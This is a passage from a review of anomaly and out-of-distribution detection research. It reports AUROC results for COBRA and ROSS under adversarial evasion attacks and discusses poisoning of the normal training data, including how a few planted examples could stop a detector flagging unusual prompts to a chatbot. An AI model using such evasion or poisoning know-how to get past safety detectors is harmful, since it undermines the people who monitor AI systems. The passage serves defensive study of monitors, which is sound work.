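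The protection also weakens when the changes are larger than those used in training. According to the paper's appendix, training on MVTecAD used changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. Raising that limit to 4/255 in the test lowered the AUROC from 0.751 to 0.561, and raising it to 8/255 lowered the AUROC to 0.342.

Pseudo-anomalies also reintroduce a guess about what abnormal inputs look like. Severe distortions resemble scratches and dents more than a different kind of object, and Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that COBRA does better on texture defects. Under attack, its AUROC was 0.738 on a second collection of industrial defects but 0.570 on ImageNet, where the anomalies were ordinary photographs of other things. Scrambling safe prompts would probably be even less useful for a chatbot, since a disguised request for a poison doesn't look like a scrambled chemistry question.

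COBRA shows that a developer can combine the two strategies by applying adversarial training to a model of normal data. The strategies address partly different problems, since the normal data determine what the detector treats as familiar, and adversarial training limits how far a small, deliberate change to an input can move the detector's score.

Adversarial training did not help COBRA recognize new kinds of anomaly in unaltered images. It lowered the average AUROC on these images from 0.907 to 0.841, and the version without it did better on all ten datasets for which the paper gives both results. This partly answers the question Zaro left open about adversarial training and unseen attack families, but results for network traffic at a fixed false-positive rate could differ from these AUROC results for images. Adversarial training also took about ten times as long on MVTecAD, at 95 hours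 instead of 9.

### Smoothing the score

Another kind of defence takes less computation because it leaves the trained model unchanged. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) studies detectors that derive their scores from an image classifier. When an attack altered only the abnormal images, by up to 8/255, a detector based on the classifier's confidence had an AUROC of 0.038 on CIFAR-10. This result is a further warning against relying on the undefended autoencoder's resistance to evasion.

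Their method, ROSS, adds random noise to an input 25 times and scores each noisy copy. It uses the median score $m$ and the typical deviation from it, $\sigma$. Here a high score means normal, and $c$ is a cut-off that 95% of normal images exceed:

$$\text{ROSS}=\min(c,m)+\max(0,\,m-c)\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)$$

The method assumes that scores vary less around normal inputs than around abnormal ones, so it gives higher final scores to inputs whose scores are both high and stable. With $c=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.05$, an input with a median score of 0.7 gets a final score of 1.7 if the deviation is 0.01, but only 0.8 if it is 0.1.

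More noise makes the detector worse at identifying abnormal images when there is no attack, and it increases protection against attacks only up to a point. The table shows this for one version of ROSS on CIFAR-10, with the attack again altering only abnormal images.

| Amount of noise | AUROC, no attack | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.543 |
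| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.505 |

No setting kept the AUROC much above chance under this attack. On CIFAR-100, every version of ROSS had an AUROC below 0.45 at the same attack strength, although the unprotected detectors did far worse. Stoica and colleagues accept that detectors with adversarial training may hold up better against stronger attacks, and present ROSS as a first line of defence.

### Tampering with the normal data

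An attacker may also be able to influence what the detector learns. *Trust The Typical* and COBRA both assume that the normal data are actually normal. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tests eleven detectors trained on normal data with 1% to 10% contamination. Attack samples among the normal data can widen the range of inputs that a detector accepts, and altered normal samples can make harmless and malicious behaviour harder to tell apart.

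In the Swahili experiment by Feng and colleagues, adding 20 examples removed most of the false alarms, which shows how little data it can take to shift a detector. If an attacker could plant a similar number of examples, the detector might stop flagging some other unusual style. Developers who refresh their normal data from live traffic are the most exposed, because users write part of the training set. Someone has to check the new examples before the detector is trained on them, and doing that well requires some knowledge of what attacks look like.
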